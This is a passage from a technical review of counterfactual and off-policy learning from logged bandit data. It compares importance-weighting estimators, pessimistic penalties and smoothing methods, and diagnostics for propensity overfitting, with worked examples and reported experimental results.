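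Gupta and colleagues therefore derive a separate baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient:

λ_grad = E[ ‖∇w‖² δ ] / E[ ‖∇w‖² ]

This formula averages the losses, counting a record more if its importance weight is highly sensitive to the parameters. Joachims and colleagues had ruled out the corresponding on-policy formula because it needs fresh samples from the current policy. The new formula averages over actions drawn from the logging policy, so the analyst can estimate it from each mini-batch of the log.

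In simulated recommendation tasks, Gupta and colleagues trained linear models with each method and averaged the results over 32 runs. With batches of 1,024 records, the gradient baseline produced considerably better policies than BanditNet or plain IPS, and it had the lowest gradient variance. When they trained on the whole log at once, recalculating λ* as the policy changed gave about the same final performance as SNIPS, but reached it faster. They did not report mean weights, so the gains could come from less noisy gradients, less propensity overfitting, or both.

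The same paper compares the estimators for evaluation. In simulations, the version with λ* always had the lowest error or came close to SNIPS, although SNIPS sometimes had the lower variance on logs of fewer than 1,000 records. On real logs from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, the average relative error was 10.8 per cent with λ*, 11.1 per cent with SNIPS, 11.4 per cent with the doubly robust estimator and 12.8 per cent with IPS. The first three are too close to rank, because each had a standard deviation of almost 4 percentage points.

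### What the 2026 result proves

Jeunen and Gupta supplied the missing theory for evaluation in February 2026. They assume independent records, bounded rewards, bounded weights with an expected value of 1, and a target policy fixed in advance. Under these conditions, the mean squared error with λ* is at most that of SNIPS plus a remainder of order 1/n². The errors are of order 1/n, so the remainder becomes negligible as the log grows. If λ* differs from the policy's true risk and the weights vary, λ* gives a strictly lower error once the log is large enough.

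The proof compares SNIPS with the additive estimator that uses the true risk as λ. The difference between them is exactly

[ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (δᵢ − R(π)) ] × (1 − Ŝ) / Ŝ

Both factors shrink as the log grows, so their product shrinks faster than either. The extra variance of SNIPS compared with λ* is therefore, in a large log,

Var(w) (R(π) − λ*)² / n

For the two adverts, this is 0.64 × 0.225² / n, or 0.0324/n. That is all of SNIPS's variance in a large log, because the estimate with λ* is exact. The advantage is small when the policies are similar, because Var(w) is then small.

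To remove the bias that comes from estimating λ*, Jeunen and Gupta suggest estimating the constant on one part of the log and the policy's value on another.

The theorem doesn't cover learning, because a learner uses the log to choose the policy. The learner can still exploit the mean weight Ŝ, since the additive estimate equals λ + Ŝ(R̂_SN − λ), which multiplies any gap between λ and the SNIPS estimate by Ŝ. In the earlier example with ten records, the memorising policy had a mean weight of 100 and a SNIPS estimate of −1. With λ = −0.9, its additive estimate would be −0.9 + 100 × (−0.1) = −10.9, although no policy can have a risk below −2. Estimating λ* from the same records wouldn't help, because all ten weights are equal and the formula would divide by a variance of 0.

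## Which later penalties replace the variance term?

A baseline changes how the learner gains from the mean weight, but it doesn't account for how uncertain an estimate is. CRM's variance penalty was meant to do that, but later researchers found faults in it. It needs an extra pass over the log in every round of training. The bound behind it contains a capacity term that is too hard to compute. The penalty also relies on clipping, which discards information about rarely logged actions.

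The replacements keep CRM's principle of judging each policy by a cautious estimate that its true risk is unlikely to exceed. Researchers call this principle *pessimism*. Some methods add a different penalty to the estimate, while others change the importance weights to make the estimate cautious.

### Distance from the logging policy

London and Sandler use PAC-Bayesian analysis, a branch of learning theory that deals with randomised predictors. They treat a policy as a distribution Q over deterministic rules. To act, the system draws a rule from Q and takes the action it prescribes. Before seeing the log, the analyst fixes a reference distribution P, the *prior*. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P, which measures how much Q differs from P and is 0 when they are identical.

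The method caps the propensities instead of the weights, so each weight is π(a|x) / max(p, τ) and can't exceed 1/τ. If losses lie between −1 and 0, then with 95 per cent confidence every Q satisfies

R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + √( 2 (R̂(π) + 1/τ) K / (τ(n − 1)) ) + 2K / (τ(n − 1)), where K = D + log(20n)

D differs from policy to policy, unlike the capacity term in the CRM bound, so a learner that moves far from the prior to fit the log incurs a larger penalty.

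The bound is a weak guarantee. With τ = 0.01, a million records and an estimate of −0.5, the margin is about 0.58 even for a policy identical to the prior. This puts the bound above 0, where it is uninformative. London and Sandler acknowledge that their bound may be looser than the CRM bound, which is tighter when the variance is small.

The bound is more useful as the source of a penalty. For policies like POEM's, with parameters θ, the analyst can centre the prior on the logging policy's parameters θ₀. D then grows with the squared distance between the two, and the learner minimises

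R̂(π_θ) + β ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective is as easy to train in mini-batches as plain IPS. Setting β too high returns the logging policy, which is a much safer failure than POEM's, since too strong a variance penalty favours a policy that avoids the log. If nobody knows θ₀, the analyst can estimate it by fitting a model to the logged actions and ignoring the losses. This made little difference in the experiments.

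London and Sandler compared the penalty with POEM on two sets of images, Fashion-MNIST (ten categories of clothing) and CIFAR-100 (100 categories of objects), which they converted into artificial logs. The table gives the percentage of test images that each policy classified correctly.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| IPS with a penalty on ‖θ‖² | 77.8 | 34.8 |
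| POEM | 80.6 | 33.4 |
| IPS with a penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖² | 79.6 | 55.5 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the difference between POEM and the distance penalty was not statistically significant, but POEM took about 25 per cent longer to train. On CIFAR-100, POEM did worse than the logging policy and the distance penalty did far better.

Part of that advantage may come from information that POEM lacked. The logging policy's parameters, θ₀, came from training on 1,000 correctly labelled images. Every method started training with all its parameters at zero, so only the distance penalty pulled the parameters towards θ₀. When the logging policy was worse than random guessing, the distance penalty did worse than the ordinary penalty on ‖θ‖².

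The distance penalty limits over-representation indirectly. Swaminathan and Joachims had noticed that a learner needs very large parameters to push the probability of every logged action towards 1. Such parameters usually lie far from θ₀. The penalty doesn't restore equivariance, because it doesn't depend on the losses.

### The worst plausible log

In *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019) start from the fact that another log would have contained the same kinds of record in different proportions. Their method scores each policy by its highest average loss across all reweightings of the records within a divergence ε of equal weights.

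If the chi-squared divergence measures the distance and ε is small, this worst case is

R̂ᴹ(π) + √(ε Var(u))

where u is again the clipped, weighted loss. This is CRM's own objective, so the variance penalty is one member of a larger family. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) goes further and treats pessimistic and distributionally robust policies as equivalent in general.

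Faury and colleagues then replaced the chi-squared divergence with the KL divergence. The worst case multiplies each record's share by exp(uᵢ/T), where a lower temperature T means more caution. For the news site's five visits, with a click counted as −1 and T = 1, the two clicks' combined share falls from 40 to 9 per cent, and the target policy's estimate rises from −0.76 to −0.17.

They repeated the POEM experiments on the same four datasets, adjusting T during training. Their method got fewer labels wrong than POEM on three of them: 1.128 against 1.157 on Scene, 2.126 against 2.191 on TMC, and 0.783 against 0.918 on LYRL. On Yeast it got slightly more wrong, 4.553 against 4.535. Norm-POEM had brought larger gains on Scene and Yeast, though in separate runs.

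The guarantee is asymptotic and applies to a policy fixed in advance. Like the variance penalty, reweighting the records can't detect a policy that inflates them all equally. If every weighted loss is −100, every reweighted average is also −100.

### What hard clipping discards

Both of these penalties still use clipped estimates. *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) shows how clipping can do harm, using an example with 100 actions and no contexts. Action 1 succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and the rate falls steadily to 0.1 per cent for action 100. The logging policy picks action 50 on 95 per cent of rounds and divides the rest evenly among the other actions.

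For a policy that always takes action 1, each record of that action has a weight of 1,980. Capping weights at 100 reduces the policy's estimated success rate from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent on average. The cap does not affect the estimate for action 50, which is about 5.1 per cent. The learner therefore chooses action 50, the one the logging policy takes most often, although action 1 succeeds almost twice as often.

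Clipping also makes training harder, because a record whose weight is above the cap has a gradient of zero. Raising small propensities to a threshold avoids this but treats all actions below the threshold as equally rare.

### Implicit exploration

A gentler correction adds a small constant γ to every propensity, so the weight becomes π/(p + γ). *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini, 2023) takes this estimator from research on online learning. It is called *implicit exploration* because adding the constant has much the same effect as mixing some uniform exploration into the logging policy.

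They argue that the errors of IPS are lopsided. When losses are at most 0, every weighted loss is at most 0 too, so the extreme values all make a policy look too good. Adding γ shrinks those values and shifts every estimate towards 0, the worst possible loss. The estimator is therefore already pessimistic, so the learner can minimise it without a separate penalty.

Suppose the learner chooses from N policies, the best of which is π\*. With 95 per cent confidence, the chosen policy's risk exceeds that of π\* by at most

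log(40N) / (γn) + 2γC, where C = E[ Σₐ π\*(a|x) |δ(x,a)| / (π₀(a|x) + γ) ]

C depends only on the actions that π\* takes, so it doesn't matter how rarely the logging policy took the others. With 1,000 policies, a million records, γ = 0.0033 and an average loss of −0.5, the limit is about 0.01 if the logging policy chose π\*'s actions half the time, and about 0.25 if it chose them 1 per cent of the time. Earlier bounds, including CRM's, required every propensity to stay above some minimum.

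Gabbianelli and colleagues also point out that if a separate penalty is too strong, the learner prefers policies that have never earned any reward to policies with good but uncertain estimates. Implicit exploration avoids this because any policy with some observed success has an estimate below 0.

In Gabbianelli and colleagues' experiments on a dataset of letters, implicit exploration performed almost identically to capping the propensities. Both worked over a wide range of settings, while a rival method with an explicit penalty needed very careful tuning. The theoretical case for pessimism is disputed. Gabbianelli and colleagues cite a result that, in the simplest bandit problems, greedy and even optimistic learners meet the same worst-case standard as pessimistic ones.

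### Exponential and logarithmic smoothing

Aouali and colleagues instead raise the propensity to a power, giving a weight of π/pᵅ with α between 0 and 1. Plain IPS is the case α = 1. This *exponential smoothing* still distinguishes rare actions from rarer ones, and the weight's gradient with respect to π is never zero.

The estimate depends heavily on α. In the example with 100 actions, α = 0.94 gives action 1 an average estimate of 6.3 per cent, enough to rank it above action 50. With α = 0.5, the average estimate is 0.2 per cent, even lower than with clipping.

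The accompanying two-sided PAC-Bayesian bound limits how far the estimate can be above or below the true risk. Aouali and colleagues explain that an upper bound alone isn't enough because, when losses lie between −1 and 0, an estimator that gives every policy a risk of 0 never understates the risk but is useless. Their bound also covers plain IPS without assuming a maximum weight, and the analyst can use it to choose α from the data.

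They minimised this bound directly on four image datasets and compared the results with those from earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds for clipped estimates. Exponential smoothing did better overall, but not when the logging policy was uniform. On the dataset where they varied the settings, an α near 0.7 worked best with poor or average logging policies. With good logging policies, an α close to 1 did just as well, so little or no smoothing was needed.

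Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, worked in the opposite order. They first derived an upper bound for a whole family of modified weights, then looked for the estimator that made it tightest. The result is

R̂_LS(π) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 − η wᵢδᵢ) / η

where η sets the amount of smoothing. For small η, each term is approximately

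wδ + (η/2)(wδ)² + (η²/3)(wδ)³ + …

The squared term acts like a variance penalty, and the later terms respond to more extreme values. With 95 per cent confidence, the true risk of a fixed policy is at most R̂_LS(π) + 3.0/(ηn). The margin is the same for every policy, so a learner choosing from a given class can minimise the estimate alone, which is a sum over records.

Sakhi and colleagues prove that their full bound is never looser than the corresponding one for implicit exploration. In practice the two are close. On one dataset with 16,384 records, the logarithmic bound was 3.5 per cent from the true risk and the implicit exploration bound 4.1 per cent, compared with 13.8 per cent for the variance-based bound for clipped IPS.

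They also tested policy selection in 110 scenarios, each with a faulty logging policy and three alternatives. Choosing by the plain IPS or SNIPS estimate sometimes led to a policy worse than the logging policy. Choosing by the logarithmic bound never did, and it found the best policy about as often as SNIPS. For learning, they used a variant that is linear in the policy's probabilities, as their PAC-Bayesian proof requires. Across 200 scenarios, it achieved 37 per cent of the possible improvement on the logging policy, about the same as implicit exploration.

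### Smoothing the whole log at once

The methods above modify each record separately. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, instead transform the whole average. In terms of losses, their estimate is

T log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(wᵢδᵢ/T) )

For a fixed temperature, Faury and colleagues obtain this same quantity from the KL divergence, apart from a constant and their use of clipped weights. An isolated large negative weighted loss has little influence, because its exponential is close to 0. If one of ten records has a weighted loss of −100 and the rest have 0, IPS gives −10 and this estimator, with T = 10, gives −1.05.

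Behnamnia and colleagues designed the estimator for noisy propensities and for rewards with infinite variance, and they prove that learning still converges in such cases, although more slowly. In a simulation with 1,000 draws from such a distribution, whose true mean was 1, the estimator's mean squared error was 0.06, compared with 1.02 for the simple average. But it had a bias of 0.16, which didn't shrink with more data because T stayed fixed. They report that it produced better learned policies than rival estimators did, including with noisy rewards and estimated propensities. Mini-batches distort the estimator because it is not a sum over records, and with a batch of one record it reduces to plain IPS.

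### One record under every method

The table applies each formula to a record with a target probability of 1, a propensity of 0.01 and a loss of −1.

| Method | Formula | Tuning parameter | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | wδ | None | Unbiased for a fixed policy | −100 |
| Clipping | min(w, M) δ | M = 10 | CRM bound with a capacity term | −10 |
| Implicit exploration | πδ / (p + γ) | γ = 0.05 | Limit on the gap to the best policy | −16.7 |
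| Exponential smoothing | πδ / pᵅ | α = 0.5 | Two-sided PAC-Bayesian bound | −10 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | −log(1 − ηwδ) / η | η = 0.1 | Upper bound on the risk | −24.0 |
| Log-sum-exponential | T log(average of exp(wδ/T)) | T = 10 | Limit on the gap to the best policy, even with infinite variance | −100 |

All ten records in the earlier memorising-policy example were like this one, so the last column also gives that policy's estimate under each method. Most of the methods reduce the reward for over-representation, but none removes it. The log-sum-exponential estimator doesn't reduce it here, because all the records are alike. SNIPS gave an estimate of −1 for the same policy.

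The amount of protection also depends on the propensities. Implicit exploration keeps every weight from exceeding 1/γ, while exponential and logarithmic smoothing have no fixed ceiling. If the propensity were 0.0001, the result would be −20 with implicit exploration, −100 with exponential smoothing and −69 with logarithmic smoothing. Milder settings protect less. With exponential smoothing at α = 0.94, the value Aouali and colleagues used in their main comparison, the record in the table would count as −76.

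None of the modified weights restores equivariance. With 100 equally likely actions, the expected mean weight of a deterministic policy falls from 1 to 0.17 under implicit exploration and to 0.1 under exponential smoothing, at the settings in the table. Adding a constant to every loss therefore changes the estimate by too little on average, as with clipping. Logarithmic smoothing isn't linear in the loss. Raising the loss in the table from −1 to −0.5 changes its result by 6.1 instead of 0.5, and the formula is undefined if the loss reaches 0.1. The analyst must therefore shift the losses below 0, as with CRM.

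The choice of formula may matter less than these differences suggest. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, derived a single bound for the common ways of modifying weights and found that the standard ones worked well.

Self-normalisation would restore equivariance, but it is harder to combine with these guarantees. London and Sandler ruled out SNIPS because their proof needs an estimate that is a sum of independent terms. In the test by Sakhi and colleagues, the SNIPS bound from *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* was 25.7 per cent away from the true risk with 16,384 records, about seven times as far as the logarithmic bound.

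## Does the problem persist in large networks and on real logs?

None of these penalties fully removes the incentive to over-represent the log, and a large neural network can do so separately for almost every record. Brandfonbrener and colleagues studied such *overparameterised* models, which have enough parameters to fit every training record exactly. In their formal account, *bandit error* is the harm from seeing only the logged actions' losses, and *action-stability* is a property of training objectives that explains much of that harm.

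### Bandit error and action-stability

Suppose a learner could see the loss of every action in each logged context. Call the policy it would then train π_F, for full feedback, and the policy it trains on the real log π_B. If π\* is the best possible policy and π_C the best one in the learner's class, the excess risk of π_B splits into three parts:

R(π_B) − R(π\*) = [R(π_C) − R(π\*)] + [R(π_F) − R(π_C)] + [R(π_B) − R(π_F)]

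The first bracket is the error from using a limited class of policies, and the second is the error from having few contexts and noisy losses. Ordinary supervised learning has both. The third bracket, averaged over possible logs, is the bandit error.

In the earlier example of the million visitors, a coin toss chose which of two adverts each visitor saw. Each visitor's better advert had a loss of −2 and the other a loss of −1. With full feedback, the learner would show each visitor their better advert, for a risk of −2. With only the log, a flexible IPS learner repeats every logged advert, for a risk of about −1.5, so the bandit error is about 0.5.

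The learner fails because its best choice for each visitor depends on the coin flip that chose the logged action. An objective is action-stable on a record if the same prediction is optimal whichever action was logged. The table compares IPS with the squared error of a loss model δ̂ for one visitor.

| Logged advert | IPS term | Policy that minimises it | Squared error | Prediction that minimises it |
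|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 2 × π(better) × (−2) | Always show the better advert | (δ̂(better) + 2)² | −2 for the better advert |
| Other | 2 × π(other) × (−1) | Always show the other advert | (δ̂(other) + 1)² | −1 for the other advert |

No single policy is optimal in both rows, so IPS is unstable here, but a loss model that predicts −2 and −1 is optimal in both. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call methods like IPS *policy-based*. *Value-based* methods, such as the direct method, fit a loss model and choose the action with the lowest predicted loss.

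A baseline can make IPS stable, but only if the shifted loss is negative for the best action and for no other. In the coin example, λ = −1.5 does this. However, a single constant rarely works for every context. If one visitor's two possible losses are 0.1 and 0.5 and another's are 0.6 and 0.9, the first needs a λ between 0.1 and 0.5 and the second needs one between 0.6 and 0.9. The baseline could vary with the context, but finding the right one is generally as hard as learning the loss model.

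For two actions, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that an overparameterised IPS learner's average excess risk on its own training contexts is at least

τ × E[ p_u(x) Δ(x) ]

where τ is the smallest propensity, p_u(x) is the probability that the objective is unstable in context x, and Δ(x) is the gap between the two expected losses. In the coin example this is 0.5 × 1 × 1, exactly the bandit error. If the logging policy had shown the better advert 90 per cent of the time, copying it would have cost only 0.1. Uniform logging keeps the variance of the weights low, but it gives a policy that copies the log more mistakes to copy.

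More data doesn't necessarily help. In this example, a policy that treats each new visitor like the most similar one in the log has a bandit error of 0.5, however large the log is. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conjecture that similar limits hold for neural networks but haven't proved it.

Bandit error is precisely defined but broader than propensity overfitting. It also includes harm from the ordinary variance of importance weights, which can mislead a learner that has only a few policies to choose from. Bandit error can also be negative. If the logging policy is nearly optimal and the losses are very noisy, a learner may do better by copying the logged actions than by fitting every loss.

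### Policy-based and value-based networks

Brandfonbrener and colleagues first tested these ideas on artificial data with two actions and ten-dimensional contexts. The expected losses were linear in the context, and the logging policy chose between the actions uniformly at random. Each log had 100 records, and the network had a hidden layer of 512 units, so it could easily fit every record.

In one test, they kept the contexts and losses fixed but redrew the logged actions 20 times, training a new network each time. The policy-based networks differed considerably on new contexts, while the value-based ones were nearly identical. In another test, they trained networks on 50 independent datasets and measured the bandit error directly, since they knew every action's loss. The error was substantial for policy-based learning and essentially zero for value-based learning.

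They then returned to the CIFAR-10 images on which BanditNet had matched full-label training, and trained ResNet-18 networks on 45,000 images with two baselines. On BanditNet's scale of losses, the baselines correspond to λ = 0.9, where the objective is stable, and λ = 1.1, where it is unstable. The unstable objective gave by far the largest bandit error. Value-based learning gave the smallest, although the stable objective did about as well on a log from BanditNet's hand-coded logging policy. Each result comes from a single run.

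BanditNet's success therefore depended partly on the task, because any λ between 0 and 1 gives a stable objective when one label is right and all the others are equally wrong. Most logs have no such clear division, so a method that performs well on converted classification data may do much worse on them. The multi-label datasets used to test POEM had graded losses, but POEM's policies were linear and couldn't fit every record separately.

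### When fitting a loss model works

The case for value-based learning rests on a bound. If every propensity is at least τ, the excess risk of the policy that follows a loss model is at most

2 √(MSE / τ)

where MSE is the model's mean squared error on new records from the logging policy. If the model's typical error is 0.01 and τ is 0.1, the limit is about 0.06. If τ is 0.0001, the limit is 2, which is uninformative when losses lie between 0 and 1. A loss model thus needs enough records of every action, much as importance weights do.

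Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect that policy-based learning may do better when the logging policy has no chance of choosing some actions, when unrecorded information affected the logged choices, when actions are continuous, or when the loss model is too simple. In earlier experiments by Dudík and colleagues, an overly simple loss model caused the direct method's large bias.

Combining a loss model with importance weights doesn't always help a large network. If the model fits every logged loss exactly, the doubly robust estimator's corrections are all zero, and the estimate depends only on the model's predictions. Fitting the model on separate records avoids this, but the objective may then become unstable again. Suppose one action always has a loss of 0 and another has a loss of −1 or 2 with equal probability, so its average is 0.5. Suppose also that the model predicts these averages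 perfectly and the logging policy chooses each action half the time. If a record shows the second action with a loss of −1, that action's estimate is 0.5 + 2 × (−1 − 0.5) = −2.5. This is lower than the first action's estimate of 0, so a learner that can treat this context separately will choose the second action, even though its average loss is higher.

### Importance weights in networks that fit every record

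A small model has to treat similar visitors alike, so importance weights shift its fit towards the records with the largest weights. A policy that can fit each record separately doesn't have to trade one record off against another, so its best fit doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found something similar in ordinary classification. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights affected the networks' predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes they had no clear effect on how many test images the networks labelled as dogs.

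The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82 per cent of the models trained with different importance weights gave a test image the same label, compared with 78 per cent of networks trained with the same importance weights but different random starting points. The comparison favours the first group, because each of its models' labels was a majority vote over nine networks. Even so, changing the importance weights seems to have affected the labels no more than changing the random starting point.

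The weights' effect also faded in BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton trained to recognise paraphrases, but only after more than 100 passes through the data. Practitioners usually train BERT on a new task for three or four passes, so weights may well still have an effect in practice. A penalty on the squared size of the parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reached the same overall conclusion from a smaller set of experiments.

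Theory explains the result for linear classifiers. Once a classifier labels every training example correctly, training can keep reducing cross-entropy, the usual loss, by enlarging the classifier's parameters. As the parameters grow, the examples nearest the boundary increasingly dominate the loss, and the boundary settles as far from them as possible. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, which doesn't change where the boundary settles. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that weights still affect how fast such a classifier converges.

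In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue that importance weights lose their effect because of the cross-entropy loss, not the large number of parameters. Cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as an example moves away from the boundary, so a small change in distance can offset any fixed weight. The weights kept their effect under a loss that shrinks more slowly. In their neural network experiments, this loss improved test accuracy by as much as 9 per cent over weighted cross-entropy.

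Byrd and Lipton suggest that their finding also matters for learning from logged decisions, though they tested only classification. Part of it does carry over. When every shifted loss is negative, IPS learning amounts to weighted classification with the logged actions as labels. The same mechanism probably applies in a network that turns scores into probabilities with exponentials, as POEM's policies do, because the remaining gain from repeating a logged action also shrinks exponentially as that action's score rises.

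When the weights have little effect on training, policies suffer more than classifiers. A classifier still learns from correct labels, but a policy trained without regard to the sizes of its losses learns to copy logged actions that may be bad. The sign of each shifted loss still matters, because it determines whether the network learns to repeat an action or avoid it. A baseline can therefore change what a large network learns even when the sizes of the weights no longer affect the result.

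Propensities also keep their effect when contexts repeat, even in a very flexible model. Suppose a site shows the same type of visitor one advert 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, and both have a loss of −1. No policy can give both adverts a probability of 1, so the learner has to compare them. The first appears nine times as often, but each record of the second has nine times the weight. The weights therefore correct for how often each advert was shown, and the two come out equal on average.

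### The Criteo advertising log

The largest comparison on real data comes from Lefortier and colleagues, who released a public test-bed, the Criteo log described earlier. Each banner held one to six products, chosen from a pool of up to about ten times as many candidates. The logging policy drew products at random in proportion to their scores, and the system recorded the probability of each complete banner.

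That probability becomes extremely small for larger banners, because it is the product of the probabilities of several choices. The table shows the clicks per 10,000 banners, estimated from the log, for a policy that picks products uniformly at random.

| Products per banner | Largest 1/p | Mean weight | Clicks, logging policy | Random policy, IPS | Random policy, SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
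| 1 | 5 × 10⁵ | 0.982 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 48.8 |
| 3 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.860 | 64.3 | 62.4 | 72.6 |
| 5 | 2 × 10¹² | 0.373 | 126.0 | 58.6 | 157.3 |
| 6 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.506 | 90.6 | 48.2 | 95.2 |

For banners with five products, the IPS estimate for random choice is 53 per cent below the logging policy, and the SNIPS estimate is 25 per cent above it. Nearly two thirds of the expected weight is missing from the log, and the 99 per cent confidence interval for the mean weight, 0.26 to 0.49, excludes the correct value of 1. IPS in effect assumes that nobody clicks on the banners that carry the missing weight, while SNIPS assumes that people click on them as often as on the weighted banners in the log. Neither assumption has much support, and Lefortier and colleagues warn that SNIPS can fail catastrophically in such cases.

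They therefore used only the 21 million banners with one product, and split them equally between training, choosing settings and the final test. Every learned policy ranked products with a linear score.

| Method | Clicks, IPS (99% interval) | Clicks, SNIPS | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 44.7 ± 2.1 | 45.4 | 0.983 |
| Logging policy | 53.5 ± 0.2 | 53.5 | 1.000 |
| Loss model | 48.4 ± 3.3 | 48.2 | 1.004 |
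| IPS | 54.1 ± 2.5 | 53.7 | 1.008 |
| Doubly robust | 57.4 ± 14.0 | 57.1 | 1.005 |
| POEM | 58.0 ± 3.4 | 57.5 | 1.010 |

POEM's estimate was 8 per cent above the logging policy's, and their intervals don't overlap. The intervals for POEM and IPS overlap, so the benefit of the variance penalty is less certain. The loss model produced a policy clearly worse than the logging policy, probably because a linear model was too simple to predict clicks well. This is the reverse of the result with large networks. Value-based learning might have done better with a more flexible model, but the experiment didn't include one.

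The mean weights near 1 suggest that the recorded propensities were sound, but they can't rule out propensity overfitting. The test records played no part in training, so their mean weight would have an expected value of 1 even if a policy had badly overfitted the training log. The click rates were also estimated from the log, not measured in a live test.

### Evidence from recommender systems

In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Raja and Vats (2025) applied importance weights to a network that learns to rank the items a user clicked above other items. Despite the title, they penalised large weights instead of the variance of the estimate. They used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset and simulated which films each user had seen, making popular films more likely to appear.

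Both weighted versions consistently beat the unweighted one on SNIPS. The penalty made early training steadier and gave a competitive final result. SNIPS estimates also varied less than IPS estimates. Raja and Vats used a validation score to stop training early, and Byrd and Lipton had found that weights do affect a network when training stops early. However, the experiment is weak evidence about real logs because the exposures and their probabilities were simulated.

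*Δ-OPE* (2024) includes large-scale live A/B tests. It estimates the difference in value between a new policy and the current one instead of estimating each value separately. A record contributes nothing to the difference if both policies give its action the same probability, so the estimate is more precise when the policies are similar. The live results were consistent with the theory and support this as a better way to compare and learn policies, but they don't show whether large networks overfit their propensities.

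### Detecting the problem in practice

An analyst can detect propensity overfitting by comparing the training records with held-out ones. The table makes this comparison for the million visitors and the two adverts, assuming that the copying policy has learned nothing useful about new visitors. The effective sample size is given as a percentage of the number of records.

| Policy | Records | Mean weight | Effective sample size | IPS estimate |
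|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every logged advert | Training | 2 | 100% | −3 |
| Repeats every logged advert | Held-out | 1 | 50% | −1.5 |
| Best policy | Training | 1 | 50% | −2 |
| Best policy | Held-out | 1 | 50% | −2 |

On the training records, the copying policy has the better estimate and the larger effective sample size. An analyst who compared models using the IPS estimate they were trained on would choose it. On the held-out records, the order is reversed. The clearest warning is that the copying policy's mean weight falls from 2 on the training records to 1 on the held-out records.

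If the mean weight is far from 1 on held-out records too, the cause is something other than propensity overfitting, perhaps missing support, a few rare actions with huge weights, or wrongly recorded propensities. London and Joachims, in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, use checks based on the mean weight to detect two such faults: a logging policy with too little randomness, and a filter that changes the system's choice after the system has recorded the propensity.

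For example, suppose a site picks advert A or B by coin toss, but a filter replaces B with A half the time because B's product is out of stock. A then appears on 75 per cent of visits, but the log gives its propensity as 0.5. The mean weight is 1.5 for a policy that always shows A and 0.5 for one that always shows B. For a policy that tosses a fair coin, every weight is 1, so the mean weight doesn't reveal the error. The analyst should therefore compute the mean weight for several policies that differ from the logging policy.

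A more direct check is to group records by their recorded propensities, as *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) recommends for experiments with two actions. If the log records a probability of 0.2 for an advert on each of 10,000 visits, the system should have shown the advert about 2,000 times, with a standard deviation of 40. A count of 2,400 would mean the log contains the wrong probabilities. The system should record the probability it passed to its random number generator.

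Neither check detects unrecorded influences on the logged choices, such as the weather in the earlier umbrella example. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* points out that propensities estimated by counting actions will match the action frequencies even when such influences exist, and that SNIPS has the same bias as IPS in this case.

Estimates from held-out records also become unreliable if the analyst uses them to choose among many models. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, Saito and Nomura (2024) trained policies on 1,000 artificial records and used the IPS estimate on another 1,000 to choose among 1,000 hyperparameter settings. The best estimate rose steadily as the search went on. With a moderately good logging policy, the true performance of the selected policy barely changed. With a very good logging policy,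 the selected policy was significantly worse than the logging policy, although its estimated performance was much better.

These policies came from loss models trained without importance weights, so the error arose entirely from selection. A more efficient search algorithm found settings with higher estimates than random search did, but its true results were worse with the very good logging policy. The doubly robust estimator led to similar failures. Saito and Nomura propose selecting with a more conservative estimate and favouring policies similar to the logging policy.

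A third set of records, like the one in the Criteo experiment, can show how much of an apparent improvement is real. It remains an unbiased test only if nobody uses it to choose between policies.

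## What happened when these methods were applied to human feedback on text?

Nearly all the logging policies described so far had some randomness, but a translation service usually has none. It shows each user the most probable translation, because a randomly chosen one would often be worse. That translation has a propensity of 1 and every other has a propensity of 0, so the support condition fails for every sentence. The number of missing actions is also enormous, as Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, count 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs for a vocabulary of 30,000 words and a length of 100.

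In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) trained translation systems on deterministic logs, and the systems improved. However, the feedback was simulated, and later studies with real human judgements had mixed results.

### Objectives for a log without randomness

Feedback on text usually comes as ratings, so the formulas from here on use rewards (r = −δ), and higher is better. The context x is the source sentence and the action a is the logged translation. With a propensity of 1, the importance weight is simply π(a|x), and the IPS estimate becomes

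V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ π(aᵢ|xᵢ)

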